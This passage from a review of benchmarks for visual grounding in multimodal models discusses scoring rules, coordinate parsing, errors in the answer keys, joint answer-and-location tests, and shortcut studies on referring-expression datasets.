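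Both rules tolerate larger position errors than the 0.5 IoU threshold for boxes. For a square object 100 pixels wide, a point 40 pixels to the right of the centre passes under either rule, but a box shifted by 40 pixels has an IoU of 0.43 and fails. A point also doesn't show the object's extent. If the model that boxed the elephant's trunk had answered with a point on the trunk, a test of whether the point is inside the elephant would have marked it correct.

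A point can distinguish some objects whose bounding boxes nearly coincide. If two pencils of the same length cross in an X, their boxes are practically the same, so a model that picks the wrong pencil still gets an IoU near 1. A point near the end of one pencil lies only on that pencil.

A mask, which marks every pixel of the object, separates the pencils and also records their extent. The scoring program can still compute IoU, counting pixels instead of rectangle areas. But a mask score may not measure the multimodal model alone. In *GenSeg-R1* (2026), the multimodal model outputs a box and two points inside the object, and a separate segmentation model, SAM 2, turns them into a mask. SAM 2 could find the true edge of a mug even if the box it received was loose.

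To compare mask models with box models, Chen and colleagues draw the tightest box around each mask. This can greatly lower the score of a mask with a small flaw. Suppose a mask covers the target on the desk perfectly but includes a few stray pixels 200 pixels to the target's right. The mask's IoU is close to 1, but the tight box is 360 pixels wide instead of 160, so the box's IoU is 0.44.

### From the model's reply to a box

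Before any of these rules apply, a program has to convert the model's reply into a correctly placed box. Shi and colleagues found that the conversion depends on which version of the image the coordinates refer to, what scale they are on, and how the model writes them. Each of these three changed some of their scores by as much as a model upgrade did.

The coordinate scale can change between versions of the same model family. Qwen2.5-VL gives coordinates in pixels, while Qwen3-VL gives them on a scale of 0 to 1,000, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says makes the model more robust to images of different sizes and shapes. *LookAnything* (2026), a study of locating what people are looking at, lists several robotics models built on Qwen2.5 that also use pixels.

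An experiment by Kang and colleagues supports that choice. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on coordinates relative to the image's size and on absolute coordinates, and relative coordinates worked better in all three output formats they tried. They attribute this to the narrower range of numbers in relative coordinates, which means each number appears more often in training.

An evaluator who upgrades the model but keeps the old parser will misread every reply. On the newer scale, the correct box for the mug on the desk is 250, 500, 350, 650. The old parser reads these numbers as pixels, which puts the box's right edge 50 pixels to the left of the mug, so the answer scores zero.

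*Think Before You Locate* (2026) measured the effect of a mismatch in coordinate scale on a set of 9,630 questions about locating things in series of medical images. The questions didn't specify a scale, so the same replies from Qwen3.5 models could be scored both as pixels and as positions from 0 to 1,000. The second reading raised mean IoU from 1.0% to 13.1% for the 9B model and from 2.6% to 13.3% for the 27B model. The mismatch explained only part of the models' poor results, since a model trained for the task reached 72.6%.

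The prompt doesn't always settle the scale. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) asks Gemma 4 for fractions between 0 and 1, but Shi and colleagues found that the model answered from 0 to 1,000 even when they asked for pixels. Gemini 4 was harder to handle because it mixed the two. In 14 of 94 replies to a request for pixels, it gave coordinates above 1,000, which can only be pixels, while most of the others appeared to be on the 0 to 1,000 scale. The share of symbols it found in a set of architectural drawings depended heavily on how they dealt with this:

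| Request and reading | Share of symbols found |
|---|---|
| Asked for pixels, all read as pixels | 0.27 |
| Asked for pixels, all read as 0 to 1,000 | 0.38 |
| Asked for pixels, scale chosen for each reply | 0.53 |
| Asked for 0 to 1,000 | 0.85 |

The order of the axes also varies, and a mistake there can be harder to notice because some boxes still score well. If a program swapped the axes of a perfect answer for "the teddy bear", the IoU would still be 0.63, because the bear is large and near the middle of the image. *Annotations as Rollouts* also gives the boxes for "woman on phone", a tall figure, and "a bus", at the right edge. The same swap would reduce the IoU of a perfect answer to 0.21 for the woman and 0 for the bus. Someone looking at the average score for a whole test set might therefore blame the model instead of the parser.

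Companies often shrink an image before the model processes it, and the model's coordinates may then refer to the smaller version. Shi and colleagues tested this with a black dot in an image of 1,600 by 1,000 pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered as if the image were 1,389 by 868, and its answers were at most 2.3 pixels off after the researchers scaled them back up. If the same shrinkage went uncorrected on the desk photograph, an otherwise perfect box around the target would have an IoU of 0.15. The error grows with distance from the top left corner.

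Some replies don't contain a readable box. Zhu and colleagues score these as zero and keep them in the total, as does *WADE* (2026), a benchmark on finding floating waste. Leaving them out can raise a model's score substantially. For example, a model that returns readable boxes for 80 of 100 items and gets 72 right scores 72% with the failures included and 90% without them. In *Think Before You Locate*, the 4B version of Qwen3.5, run with step-by-step reasoning, gave a readable box for only 6,368 of the 9,630 questions. Its scores mainly reflected these format failures, and rereading its coordinates on the other scale made almost no difference.

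Parsers also vary in how much they repair replies. *RSLiveBench-UAV* rejects a box if its corners are in the wrong order. *SCVIB* (2026), a study of finding personal objects over several turns of conversation, swaps reversed corners and trims boxes that go beyond the image. *HumaniBench* (2025) uses a prompt to have any reply rewritten in a standard form, including replies that give a box as one corner plus a width and a height.

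A model using that last format would give the target mug's box as 400, 600, 160, 180. A strict parser would reject this because 160 is less than 400. A parser that swaps corners would read it as a box from (160, 180) to (400, 600), which touches the mug's box only at one corner. Either way the score is zero, though the model located the mug perfectly. The conversion in *HumaniBench* would recover the right box.

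Evaluators can reduce such failures by writing a prompt for each model. *Robix* does this because the models it compares cannot all follow one output format. *IoU-PD* instead uses the same prompt and parser for every model, which may penalize a model that learned a different format.

When a reply contains several boxes, a program that scores only one must choose which to use. The parser in *Think Before You Locate* takes the first. The parser in *SCVIB* looks first in the part of the reply marked as the final answer and can fall back on the last box it finds. The choice matters for models that reason in text, because they may mention other boxes while reasoning. Some questions in *Think Before You Locate* give the model a reference box in one image and ask it to track the object. The 4B model earned most of its score on these questions by restating the reference box. Scoring every box requires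 measures for sets, which make sense only when an expression may fit more than one object.

### Errors in the answer key

Even if the parser reads the model's box correctly, the annotation used to score it may be wrong. Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test splits of the RefCOCO family by hand, removed the faulty items, and retested four models from 2022 to 2023. CogVLM-Grounding scored highest, and the last two columns of the table show its Acc@0.5.

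| Test set | Expressions | Faulty | Error rate | Original score | Score after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 21,586 | 3,054 | 14% | 92.44% | 94.58% |
| RefCOCO+ | 21,373 | 5,201 | 24% | 88.55% | 91.43% |
| RefCOCOg | 14,498 | 675 | 5% | 90.67% | 92.36% |

The supplement to the 2025 version of *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* illustrates three kinds of error:

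- The expression fits several objects, as with "white couch" or "man with glasses on".
- The box is inaccurate, as with "tail of elephant" or "name on oven".
- The expression doesn't match the target, either because it is too vague or because it fits nothing in the image. Examples are "next to him" and "yep".

Some of the boxes are probably inaccurate because COCO's categories include elephants and ovens but not tails or names. If a player described part of an object, the box in the dataset may surround the whole object.

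An expression like "yep" probably got into the dataset because a player in the two-player game clicked the right object by luck. The game may also explain why RefCOCO+ has the most errors, since its players couldn't use location words, which are often the easiest way to tell similar objects apart. RefCOCOg, which didn't use the game, has the fewest errors.

A 14% error rate doesn't limit scores to 86%, as CogVLM-Grounding's original 92.44% on RefCOCO makes clear. If the cleaned set is simply the original without the faulty items, its accuracy r on the faulty items follows from the two scores:

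92.44 = 0.8585 × 94.58 + 0.1415 × r

This gives an r of about 79%, compared with about 80% for RefCOCO+ and 56% for RefCOCOg. Many of the items that the checkers rejected were therefore still easy to answer in a way that was scored as correct. A typo may leave the meaning clear, an inaccurate box may still overlap the right one by half, and a model may choose the same one of two white couches as the annotator, perhaps because it is more prominent. Models trained on the same collections may also have learned the annotators' habits.

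The faulty items still account for a large share of a strong model's misses. CogVLM-Grounding missed about 1,630 items on the original RefCOCO, and by the same calculation about 630 of those, or 38%, were faulty. On RefCOCO+ the share was about 43%. This share is likely to grow as models get better at the sound items.

Cleaning raised every score, by between 1.57 and 3.08 points. It didn't change the order of the models on any of the three sets, but it changed the gap between some pairs of models by as much as 0.85 points on RefCOCO and 0.76 on RefCOCO+. On RefCOCOg, which had fewer errors, no gap changed by more than 0.11 points.

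The difference between two models' scores also depends partly on which images are in the test set. Zhu and colleagues estimated this effect for the two models they trained. On RefCOCO the difference was 0.34 points, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.93. On RefCOCOg it was −0.76 points, with an interval from −1.41 to −0.13. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs of the same model or for errors in the labels.

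A lead of less than a point near the top of RefCOCO or RefCOCO+ is therefore weak evidence that one model grounds language better than another. A lead of two points is more likely to be real, since cleaning never changed a gap by that much. Even so, two points on RefCOCO is about 430 items, and the set has more than 3,000 faulty ones. Chen and colleagues have released cleaned versions of all three benchmarks, so checking whether the lead holds on the cleaned set would be an easy precaution.

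### Ref-L4

Chen and colleagues also built a larger and more difficult test, Ref-L4. It has 45,341 expressions for 18,653 objects in 9,735 images. The objects fall into 365 categories, compared with fewer than 80 in the RefCOCO family. The expressions average 24.2 words. One describes a pale green eraser with a picture of a bear on it, then its plastic wrapper, its place in the image and the art materials around it.

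About three quarters of the objects come from the cleaned RefCOCO family, and the rest come from Objects365, a large object detection dataset. The team generally chose Objects365 images with more than 20 objects from more than 10 categories, and dropped objects that were difficult to describe uniquely. They produced the expressions in four steps:

1. GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, described a cropped picture of the object. Objects from the RefCOCO family skipped this step because they already had a short expression.
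2. GPT-4V then received the full image with the object circled in red, along with the short description as a hint, and wrote a longer expression.
3. People corrected the result and checked that it fitted only the intended object.
4. GPT-4 rephrased the expressions, and people checked them again.

Because of the rephrasing, each object has an average of about 2.4 expressions. This helps test whether a model handles different wordings, but it also means the 45,341 items are not independent, so they provide less statistical certainty than their number suggests.

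The team tested 24 models in 2024. CogVLM-Grounding was again the best, with an accuracy of 81.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 48.4% at 0.9, and an mAcc of 66.1%. Its mAcc fell to 52.6% when averaged over the 365 categories instead of over all expressions, which suggests that higher accuracy on common categories raised the overall score. In the later tests by Pang and Oh, Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.4% at 0.5 and 31.7% at 0.9.

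The models' ranking depended on the threshold here too. At 0.5, SPHINX scored 74.8% and OFA-Large 72.5%, but at 0.9, SPHINX scored 21.2% and OFA-Large 45.0%.

Ref-L4 also reports scores by object size. At the 0.5 threshold, ONE-PEACE got 83.8% on objects with an area above 256 × 256 pixels, but 22.2% on those below 128 × 128. Smaller objects leave a smaller margin for error in pixels, which may explain some of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because CogVLM-Grounding had the same margins and got 75.1% on the small objects and 77.9% on the large ones.

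GPT-4V came last, with 9.9% at the 0.5 threshold, on expressions it had helped to write. The prompt asked for pixel coordinates and gave the size of the image. The low score could mean that GPT-4V failed to find the objects, or that it found them but gave inaccurate coordinates. Newer models from the same company give far more precise coordinates. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for the position of the black dot, both answers were within about a pixel.

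## Experiments that ask one model for both words and a location

The colour question about the desk showed that a model can answer correctly after looking at the wrong mug. To measure how often this happens, researchers need an answer and a location from the same model for the same image, and several teams collected both in 2025 and 2026. They found that right answers often come with wrong locations, but part of the mismatch comes from how the researchers asked for the location or who drew it.

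### Answer first or box first

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MM-GCoT, a test of 994 questions about photographs. Many of the questions identify an object by its relation to other objects. One asks for the colour of the desktop figurine next to the black and brown computer mouse near the keyboard. The answer is "yellow", and the correct box surrounds the figurine. The test has 459 questions about attributes such as colour, 329 about what an object is, and 206 that need a yes or no.

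Each model gets three scores. Answer accuracy is the share of answers that match the stored text, and box accuracy is Acc@0.5. The third score measures how far the two agree:

consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

The consistency score excludes questions where the answer and the box are both wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, draws 50 correct boxes and gets both right on 45 questions, then it gets at least one right on 85, and its consistency is 45/85, or 53%.

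The team tested 12 models in two ways. In one, the model answered the question and then gave a box in its next turn. In the other, it gave the box first. These are some of the results, averaged over the three types of question:

| Model | Answers (answer first) | Boxes (answer first) | Answers (box first) | Boxes (box first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.8% | 48.5% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
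| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 52.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 9.6% | 75.4% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0% | 47.2% | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 75.7% | 16.5% | 72.8% | 16.2% |

The answer-first results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B look like clear evidence of poor grounding. The model got 74.8% of answers and 39.6% of boxes right, so it gave a right answer with a wrong box on at least 35% of questions.

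But the model got 75.4% of boxes right when it gave them first, with the same images and questions. It could evidently locate most of the objects it had missed in the other order, so 39.6% doesn't measure how well it can link words to objects. Part of the problem may be the follow-up request, since it isn't obvious what to put a box around when the answer is "yes".

It is just as hard to attribute the 9.6% score for answers to a failure of vision. The model scored 23.3% on yes/no questions, well below chance, and 0.3% on questions about what an object is, or one correct answer in 329. Wu and colleagues note that some models, such as the 3B version, did not follow the requested output format when they had to give the box first. A model that answered a yes/no question with a second set of coordinates would score zero even if it had seen the object clearly.

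The gap nearly disappears if each Qwen model is scored on each task using whichever order gives it the higher score. The 72B model then gets 74.8% of answers and 75.4% of boxes right, and the 7B model gets 73.1% and 72.6%. This doesn't help a user who needs both in one conversation, but it means the answer-first gap comes largely from combining the two tasks.

LLaVA-OneVision-72B, by contrast, got fewer than 17% of boxes right in either order. The format of its boxes could partly explain these low scores. The smallest model in the same family scored zero on boxes in both orders, which suggests that the scoring program could not use its replies.

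Wu and colleagues also point out that the 72B Qwen model had a lower answer-first consistency than the 7B model, at 39.0% against 56.8%, and conclude that larger models are no less prone to answers without visual support. However, consistency depends heavily on the two accuracies. Let a be answer accuracy, g box accuracy and c consistency. The share of questions with both right, j, is then

j = c(a + g) / (1 + c)

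For attribute questions, the 72B model had a = 75.5%, g = 44.7% and c = 41.6%, which gives j = 35.3%. If correct answers and correct boxes had been independent, j would have been 33.7%. For the 7B model, j was 54.7%, compared with 53.4% under independence. The link between answering and locating was therefore similarly weak in both models, and the larger model was less consistent mainly because its box accuracy was lower.

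The link was stronger for questions that asked what an object was. By the same calculation, the 7B model drew a correct box for 78% of the questions it answered correctly and 45% of those it got wrong. That makes sense, because a model usually has to find an object to name it but can more easily guess a colour.

### One score for the answer and the evidence

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the answer and the location in one score. Each of its 1,157 items has a question, a reference answer and a mask over the part of the image that supports the answer. The images range from street scenes to geometry diagrams, and the questions include counting, comparing and reading text. In 314 items, the correct mask is empty because the question has no valid visual evidence, often because it refers to something absent from the image.

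A language model judges whether the answer is correct, which gives an answer score Sₐ of 1 or 0. The mask score Sₘ runs from 0 to 1. If the image contains evidence, the scoring program pairs the predicted masks with the correct ones so as to maximize their total IoU, then divides that total by the number of masks in the larger set. If there is no evidence to mark, an empty mask scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The joint score for the item, called GROVE, is

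S = √(max(Sₐ, 0.1) × max(Sₘ, 0.1))

and a system's result is the average over all items, usually multiplied by 100.

The square root of the product is a geometric mean, which penalizes a system that does well on only one part. Because of the minimum of 0.1, a wrong answer still leaves some credit for a good mask. A right answer with no valid mask scores √0.1, or about 0.32, and an item with both parts wrong scores 0.1. A system that always gave a wrong answer and an empty mask would score 15.9 out of 100, because it would get 0.32 on each of the 314 items with nothing to mark. Four of the 14 systems in the study scored lower.

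These are results for the 843 items with a real target:

| System | Answers correct | Mean mask score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with SAM3 | 70.3% | 13.8% | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking with SAM3 | 69.2% | 32.6% | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with SAM3 | 56.1% | 28.7% | 37.6 |
| Sa2VA-8B | 37.1% | 28.8% | 31.0 |

Gemini had the most correct answers and the worst masks in this group. It would still score about 25 of its 33.5 points if all its masks were blank, so the joint score overstates how often it supplied usable evidence.

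In the first three systems, the multimodal model writes a text prompt and SAM3, a separate segmentation model, turns it into a mask, so Gemini did not draw the masks itself. Nasr Azadani and colleagues report that when they built the benchmark, SAM3 often failed to pick out a specific object from a text prompt and handled fine structures in scientific images poorly, so annotators drew or corrected masks by hand.

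In the desk example, a model might answer a question correctly and write "white mug left of the laptop" as its prompt, but SAM3 might then mark all four white mugs. One mask would fit perfectly and the other three would be extra, so Sₘ would be 1/4 and the joint score would be 0.5, even though the multimodal model made no mistake.

SAM3 can't fully explain Gemini's result, since GPT-5.4 used the same segmenter and got more than twice the mask score. The models may have written prompts of different quality. Gemini's system may also have returned an empty mask too readily. It did so on 92% of the items with nothing to mark, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a tendency to return empty masks would raise that figure while lowering the score on items that have a target.

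On individual items, systems sometimes got only the words or only the location right. Several correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular but marked irrelevant parts of the image. For another image, systems marked a blue vehicle accurately but said it was to the right of a truck when it was ahead of the truck. A test of location alone would not have detected this second error.

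Nasr Azadani and colleagues argue that joint scores are low because models often give right answers on some items and good masks on others. Their examples confirm that this happens, but its frequency can't be worked out from the averages, because poor masks would lower the joint score even if every good mask came with a right answer.

### Errors and evidence in captions

There is less evidence of this kind for captions, partly because a caption can mention many things and a single box can't cover them. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) avoids this problem by focusing on mistakes. A model gets an image and a sentence that usually describes it wrongly, and has to explain the error and draw a box around the part of the image that reveals it. The test set has 5,606 sentences, which were either written by models or used to generate the images. GPT-5 rates each explanation, and the table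 gives the ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Explanation | Boxes at IoU 0.3 | Boxes at 0.5 | Boxes at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 15.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% |

GPT-5 explained errors better than Qwen3-VL-30B, though it may have had an advantage because it also judged the explanations. It had fewer correct boxes at the usual threshold of 0.5. Its boxes were often loose, and about half of those that passed at 0.3 failed at 0.5, compared with about a quarter for the larger Qwen model. Loose boxes explain only part of GPT-5's low score, because it missed about two thirds of the time even at 0.3.

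The right place for the box is also less clear than in REC, where the expression names the target. If the caption for the desk is "the blue mug is right of the laptop", a model could reasonably box the blue mug, the space where the caption puts it, or the white mugs that are actually there. If the caption mentions a computer mouse and there isn't one, there is no object to box. Annotators drew an average of 1.32 boxes per image and settled these cases by judgment, so a model could fully understand a mistake and still choose a different region than they did.

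In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to measure which image regions a model uses when it processes each part of a caption. They use the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each region contributes to processing a word, rather than asking the model for a location. Their benchmark covers 1,000 images and 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and actions, with 31,433 masks marking the evidence for them.

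The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers build a caption from the concepts labelled in the image, and give every model the same image and caption.
2. For each concept, they extract a map of the model's attention over the image.
3. They compare the map with the concept's mask.

Using the same caption for every model prevents a model from gaining an advantage by mentioning only easy things. The main results therefore concern captions the models read rather than wrote.

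One of the two scores, pointing accuracy, is the share of concepts whose point of highest attention falls inside the mask. The best of 26 open models, InternVL3.5-38B, reached 38.7%, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The other, average precision, measures how well the whole map separates the mask from the rest of the image. The best result was 31.2, compared with 5.8 for random maps.

These figures are well above chance, but 38.7% is not a reliable estimate of the share of words that a model grounds correctly. Attention is an indirect measure of what a model uses, and its match with the masks depends on the layer, peaking in the middle to late layers. Some masks are also questionable. Automatic tools produced most of the new ones, and in a check of 500 verification results, 12.7% of human ratings were negative.

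Chen and colleagues also tested three models that other teams had trained further to produce visual reasoning or grounded output. Pointing accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. A model can therefore learn to produce better boxes with little change in its attention maps, so VIGOR cannot replace a test of the boxes themselves.

### Whether models that locate well also answer well

If a model needs to find an object to answer a question about it, it should answer correctly more often when its bounding box is accurate. *LOCUS* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on V*Bench, a set of 191 questions that mostly depend on small details in large photographs. For questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour, the study separately asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to locate the object. The model's boxes had a higher average IoU on the questions it answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest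 when the box missed the object completely, and it rose with IoU. Qwen3-VL-4B showed broadly the same pattern.

Differences in difficulty between photographs could produce this pattern, since a large, clear object is easier both to draw a box around and to describe. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that finding the object caused the right answer.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the cause. The team blacked out everything except the relevant objects, without enlarging them, and asked the V*Bench questions again. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.9%, a net gain of 12 questions. The details were already visible in the original images, so the rest of the image had apparently interfered on those questions. The model still got 27 of the 191 questions wrong, and it must have failed on these for some other reason, such as misjudging a colour.

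Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the VIGOR scores of 16 models and their average results on three tests of hallucination, including POPE. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The correlation may also arise because newer models are better at both.

The *MAGIC* benchmark (Wu, Seoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker result. Models answer questions about photographs marked with numbered boxes, some relevant and others distractions. As a model reasons, it refers to the boxes it is using, and the researchers compare these with the relevant ones, which they identified partly from recordings of people's eye movements. This tests which evidence the model chooses without requiring it to produce coordinates.

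The paper describes accuracy as rising "almost linearly" with the choice of relevant boxes, but across the 15 models in its results the correlation between the two main scores is only about 0.39, or about 0.18 without Llama 3.2, which did badly on both. Gemma 3 12B had the highest box score, 67.7, but answered 54.6% of questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 scored 63.7 on boxes and answered 74.4% correctly. Choosing relevant regions is probably useful, but it doesn't predict very well which model will answer best.

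### What training on locations changes

Training experiments give better evidence about cause, because researchers can compare the same model with and without training in locating things. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 pairs of images, each a photograph and a small piece cut from it. The model had to locate the piece in the photograph, and its reward depended mainly on the IoU of its box. This training included no question answering.

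Its accuracy on V*Bench still rose from 79.6% to 87.4%, or 15 more correct answers. POPE accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.6%, and Acc@0.5 on RefCOCO rose from 84.4% to 86.5%. This is good evidence that practice at locating objects can improve answers, at least when the questions depend on small details.

In a variant, the team replaced the cut-out piece with a written description of the same object, which makes the task ordinary REC. V*Bench accuracy rose to 83.8%, about half the gain from using the cut-out, and the POPE score barely changed, at 85.0%. This may be because a short description of a small object can leave out details that the picture contains.

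The size of the objects mattered too:

| Training objects | V*Bench answers | RefCOCO boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| Over 10% of the image | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| 70% under 1% of the image, 30% from 1% to 5% | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| All under 1% of the image | 86.9% | 74.4% |

When trained only on tiny objects, the model answered many more V*Bench questions correctly than before but lost 10 points on RefCOCO. Tao and colleagues suggest that it had become biased towards small boxes. If so, it may still have found the right object in many RefCOCO images but drawn the box too small. A model's box score can fall even as it gets better at finding the details it needs to answer a question.

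In other experiments, training improved boxes far more than words. Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on examples in which each reasoning step comes with a box. On MM-GCoT, box accuracy rose from 9.8% to 63.3%, while answer accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 74.5%. Gao and colleagues trained a model on about 35,000 sentences with annotated errors. Its box score at IoU 0.5 rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, while its explanation score rose from 54 to 58. Answers and explanations would probably have improved more if poor location had been the main obstacle to them. Some of the improvement in boxes may have come from learning the required format.

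Training a model to locate objects can even make its answers worse. *PixFoundation* (Siam, 2025) tested models trained to draw masks alongside ordinary multimodal models that passed a box or a point to a segmenter. One of its two test sets, PixMMVP, has 300 images and pairs each question with an expression referring to the object the question is about, so the model has to answer about and locate the same object.

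| Model | Trained to draw masks | Answers correct | Mean mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaMM-7B | Yes | 2.7% | 47.4% |
| LISA-7B | Yes | 7.3% | 42.9% |
| OMG-LLaVA-7B | Yes | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| RGA-7B | Yes | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B with SAM | No | 39.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SAM | No | 54.7% | 37.6% |

GLaMM was better than Qwen2.5-VL at marking the object a question was about, but it almost never answered correctly. It often referred to a mask instead of answering, so it seems to have lost the tendency to answer questions, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the image. A REC score alone would not show this failure.

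RGA shows that the loss is avoidable. It builds on Qwen2.5-VL, and its developers trained it on questions and answers as well as masks. Its masks were much better than those of Qwen2.5-VL with a segmenter, and its answers were only slightly worse. On Siam's other test set, PixCV-Bench, it answered more questions correctly (72.6% against 60.8%). However, its accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. The 51.3% on PixMMVP came from prompts that asked for the letter of an option, and RGA got only 5.3% when it could reply freely.

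### Training on locations and invented objects

A popular idea in 2023 was that models would invent fewer objects if they learned to locate the ones they mentioned. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš tested this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) by training several versions of the same small models. The basic version learned from captions and yes/no questions. Another version also got 640,000 examples of referring expressions, half from the RefCOCO family and half from the Visual Genome dataset. It learned both to find the region an expression describes and to describe a given region.

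The researchers measured invented objects with a form of CHAIRᵢ that matches phrases by meaning instead of exact words. They used COCO photographs and also Objects365, which the models had not seen in training. Lower figures are better:

| Language model | COCO, basic | COCO, with expressions | Objects365, basic | Objects365, with expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
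| Phi-3-mini | 3.3% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 3.4% | 12.4% | 12.9% |

Llama-3 improved somewhat on Objects365, but the other differences were small, with some gains and some losses. The models had learned to locate objects to some extent, and 62% to 67% of their boxes on RefCOCO were correct. Adding a third kind of training, in which the model writes captions with boxes for the objects, raised this to between 71% and 74%, but it did not consistently reduce invented objects either.

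Geigle and colleagues report no consistent improvement on POPE, but in their figures, training on expressions raised accuracy when the absent objects were plausible for the scene and lowered it when they were random. This pattern held in all 12 comparisons, which covered three sets of objects and four models (the three in the table and a second Vicuna with a different link to the image encoder).

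A model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would produce this pattern. It would reject more of the plausible absent objects, which models often report as present. It would gain little on random absent objects, which are easy to reject, and would lose points by denying objects that are present. The training may therefore have changed how the models answered without improving their visual perception. Tao and colleagues later found that training with written descriptions left POPE scores almost unchanged, which is consistent with this explanation.

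Geigle and colleagues used small models and less training than many developers, and they say that larger-scale training might still reduce invented objects. Their models were also weak at REC by current standards. The experiment suggests that adding referring expressions to the training data doesn't bring a quick benefit, but it doesn't show whether a model that locates objects reliably would benefit.

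They also prompted the trained models to include bounding boxes in their captions. This slightly reduced object hallucination, mostly on Objects365, but the captions mentioned fewer objects overall. For a painting of a vase and oranges, one model's caption included a nonexistent woman and a box for her. In another image, the model correctly placed a box around a rhinoceros but labeled the animal an elephant.

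## Finding the object without understanding the description

A correct box shows which object a model picked, but not how much of the expression it used. A model that ignored the word "white" in "the white mug left of the laptop" would still have an even chance of finding the target, because only two of the five mugs are on that side. A "shortcut" is any way to get an item right without using all the words or the relevant part of the image. Researchers usually look for shortcuts by removing or scrambling part of the input and measuring how much the score drops.

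### Choosing from the image alone

In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) trained a neural network called CMN on RefCOCOg in the normal way, then trained it again from scratch on the images without any expressions. They supplied the correct boxes for the objects in each image, so the network only had to choose one of them.

| System | Target ranked first | Target in top two | Target in top three |
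|---|---|---|---|
| CMN with expressions | 70.5% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| CMN without expressions | 41.1% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| Random choice | 20.4% | 40.3% | 55.7% |

Cirik and colleagues point out that the image-only version had the target among its top two choices more often than the full version ranked it first. That comparison gives the image-only version two guesses and the full version one. With one guess each, the image-only version was right 41.1% of the time and the full version 70.5%. The expression clearly helped, but the system still did twice as well as chance without it.

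Much of this comes from the rule that every RefCOCOg image must contain other objects of the target's type. A system can learn that the only laptop on a desk is never the target and choose among the mugs instead. Some categories also rarely appear more than once in a photograph, so they are rarely the target. Of 90 object categories, 43 were the target less than 1% of the time they appeared.

In other experiments, Cirik and colleagues altered the expressions. Shuffling the words lowered CMN's accuracy from 70.5% to 67.5%, and a second system's from 68.4% to 63.0%. With only the nouns and adjectives, the systems scored 68.7% and 64.4%. Both were designed to use relationships between objects, which English mostly expresses with verbs and prepositions, yet they lost little accuracy without those words.

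Because the team retrained the systems on the altered expressions, the results show how much a system can achieve with limited information. They don't show that the ordinary version of CMN ignored word order. It may have used word order, even if the retrained version learned to rely on other clues.

### Shuffled words and swapped targets

People can often find the object without word order too. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, shuffled the words of each expression in the RefCOCOg test set and asked five online workers to pick the object from a set of boxes. For 83.7% of the items, at least three of the five chose correctly.

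Word order may still matter for those items, since people can often work out the original order. The words of "the larger of two giraffes" have only one sensible arrangement, but those of "the blue bike behind the red car" can also form "the red car behind the blue bike", which describes a different object.

Akula and colleagues used such reversals to build Ref-Adv (2020), a test with 3,704 expressions. They started with the 1,568 items that people had failed to solve from shuffled words. For each item, they chose a new target, the object that people had most often confused with the original one. Three workers each wrote an expression for the new target, reusing most of the original expression's content words. Three more workers checked each expression, and the team kept it if at least two found the right object.

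They trained four systems on ordinary RefCOCOg data and tested them on the items people had solved from shuffled words (easy), the items people hadn't (hard), and the new expressions:

| System | Easy | Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| CMN | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MattNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People, on 100 items from each | 98% | 95% | 96% |

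The last two columns also roughly show how often a system responded to the change in wording. A system that used only the objects and colours mentioned in an expression would choose the same box for both bike expressions, and could be right about only one. Its scores on the hard items and on Ref-Adv (2020) could therefore total at most about 100%. GroundNet's scores total 97%, MattNet's 121% and ViLBERT's 143%. ViLBERT must have changed its choice correctly in many pairs, though it still scored far below people.

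The estimate is rough because some original items have more new expressions than others. Some of the new expressions also differ by a word such as "not", so a system could respond to the change without using word order.

### Scores in 2026 and familiar images

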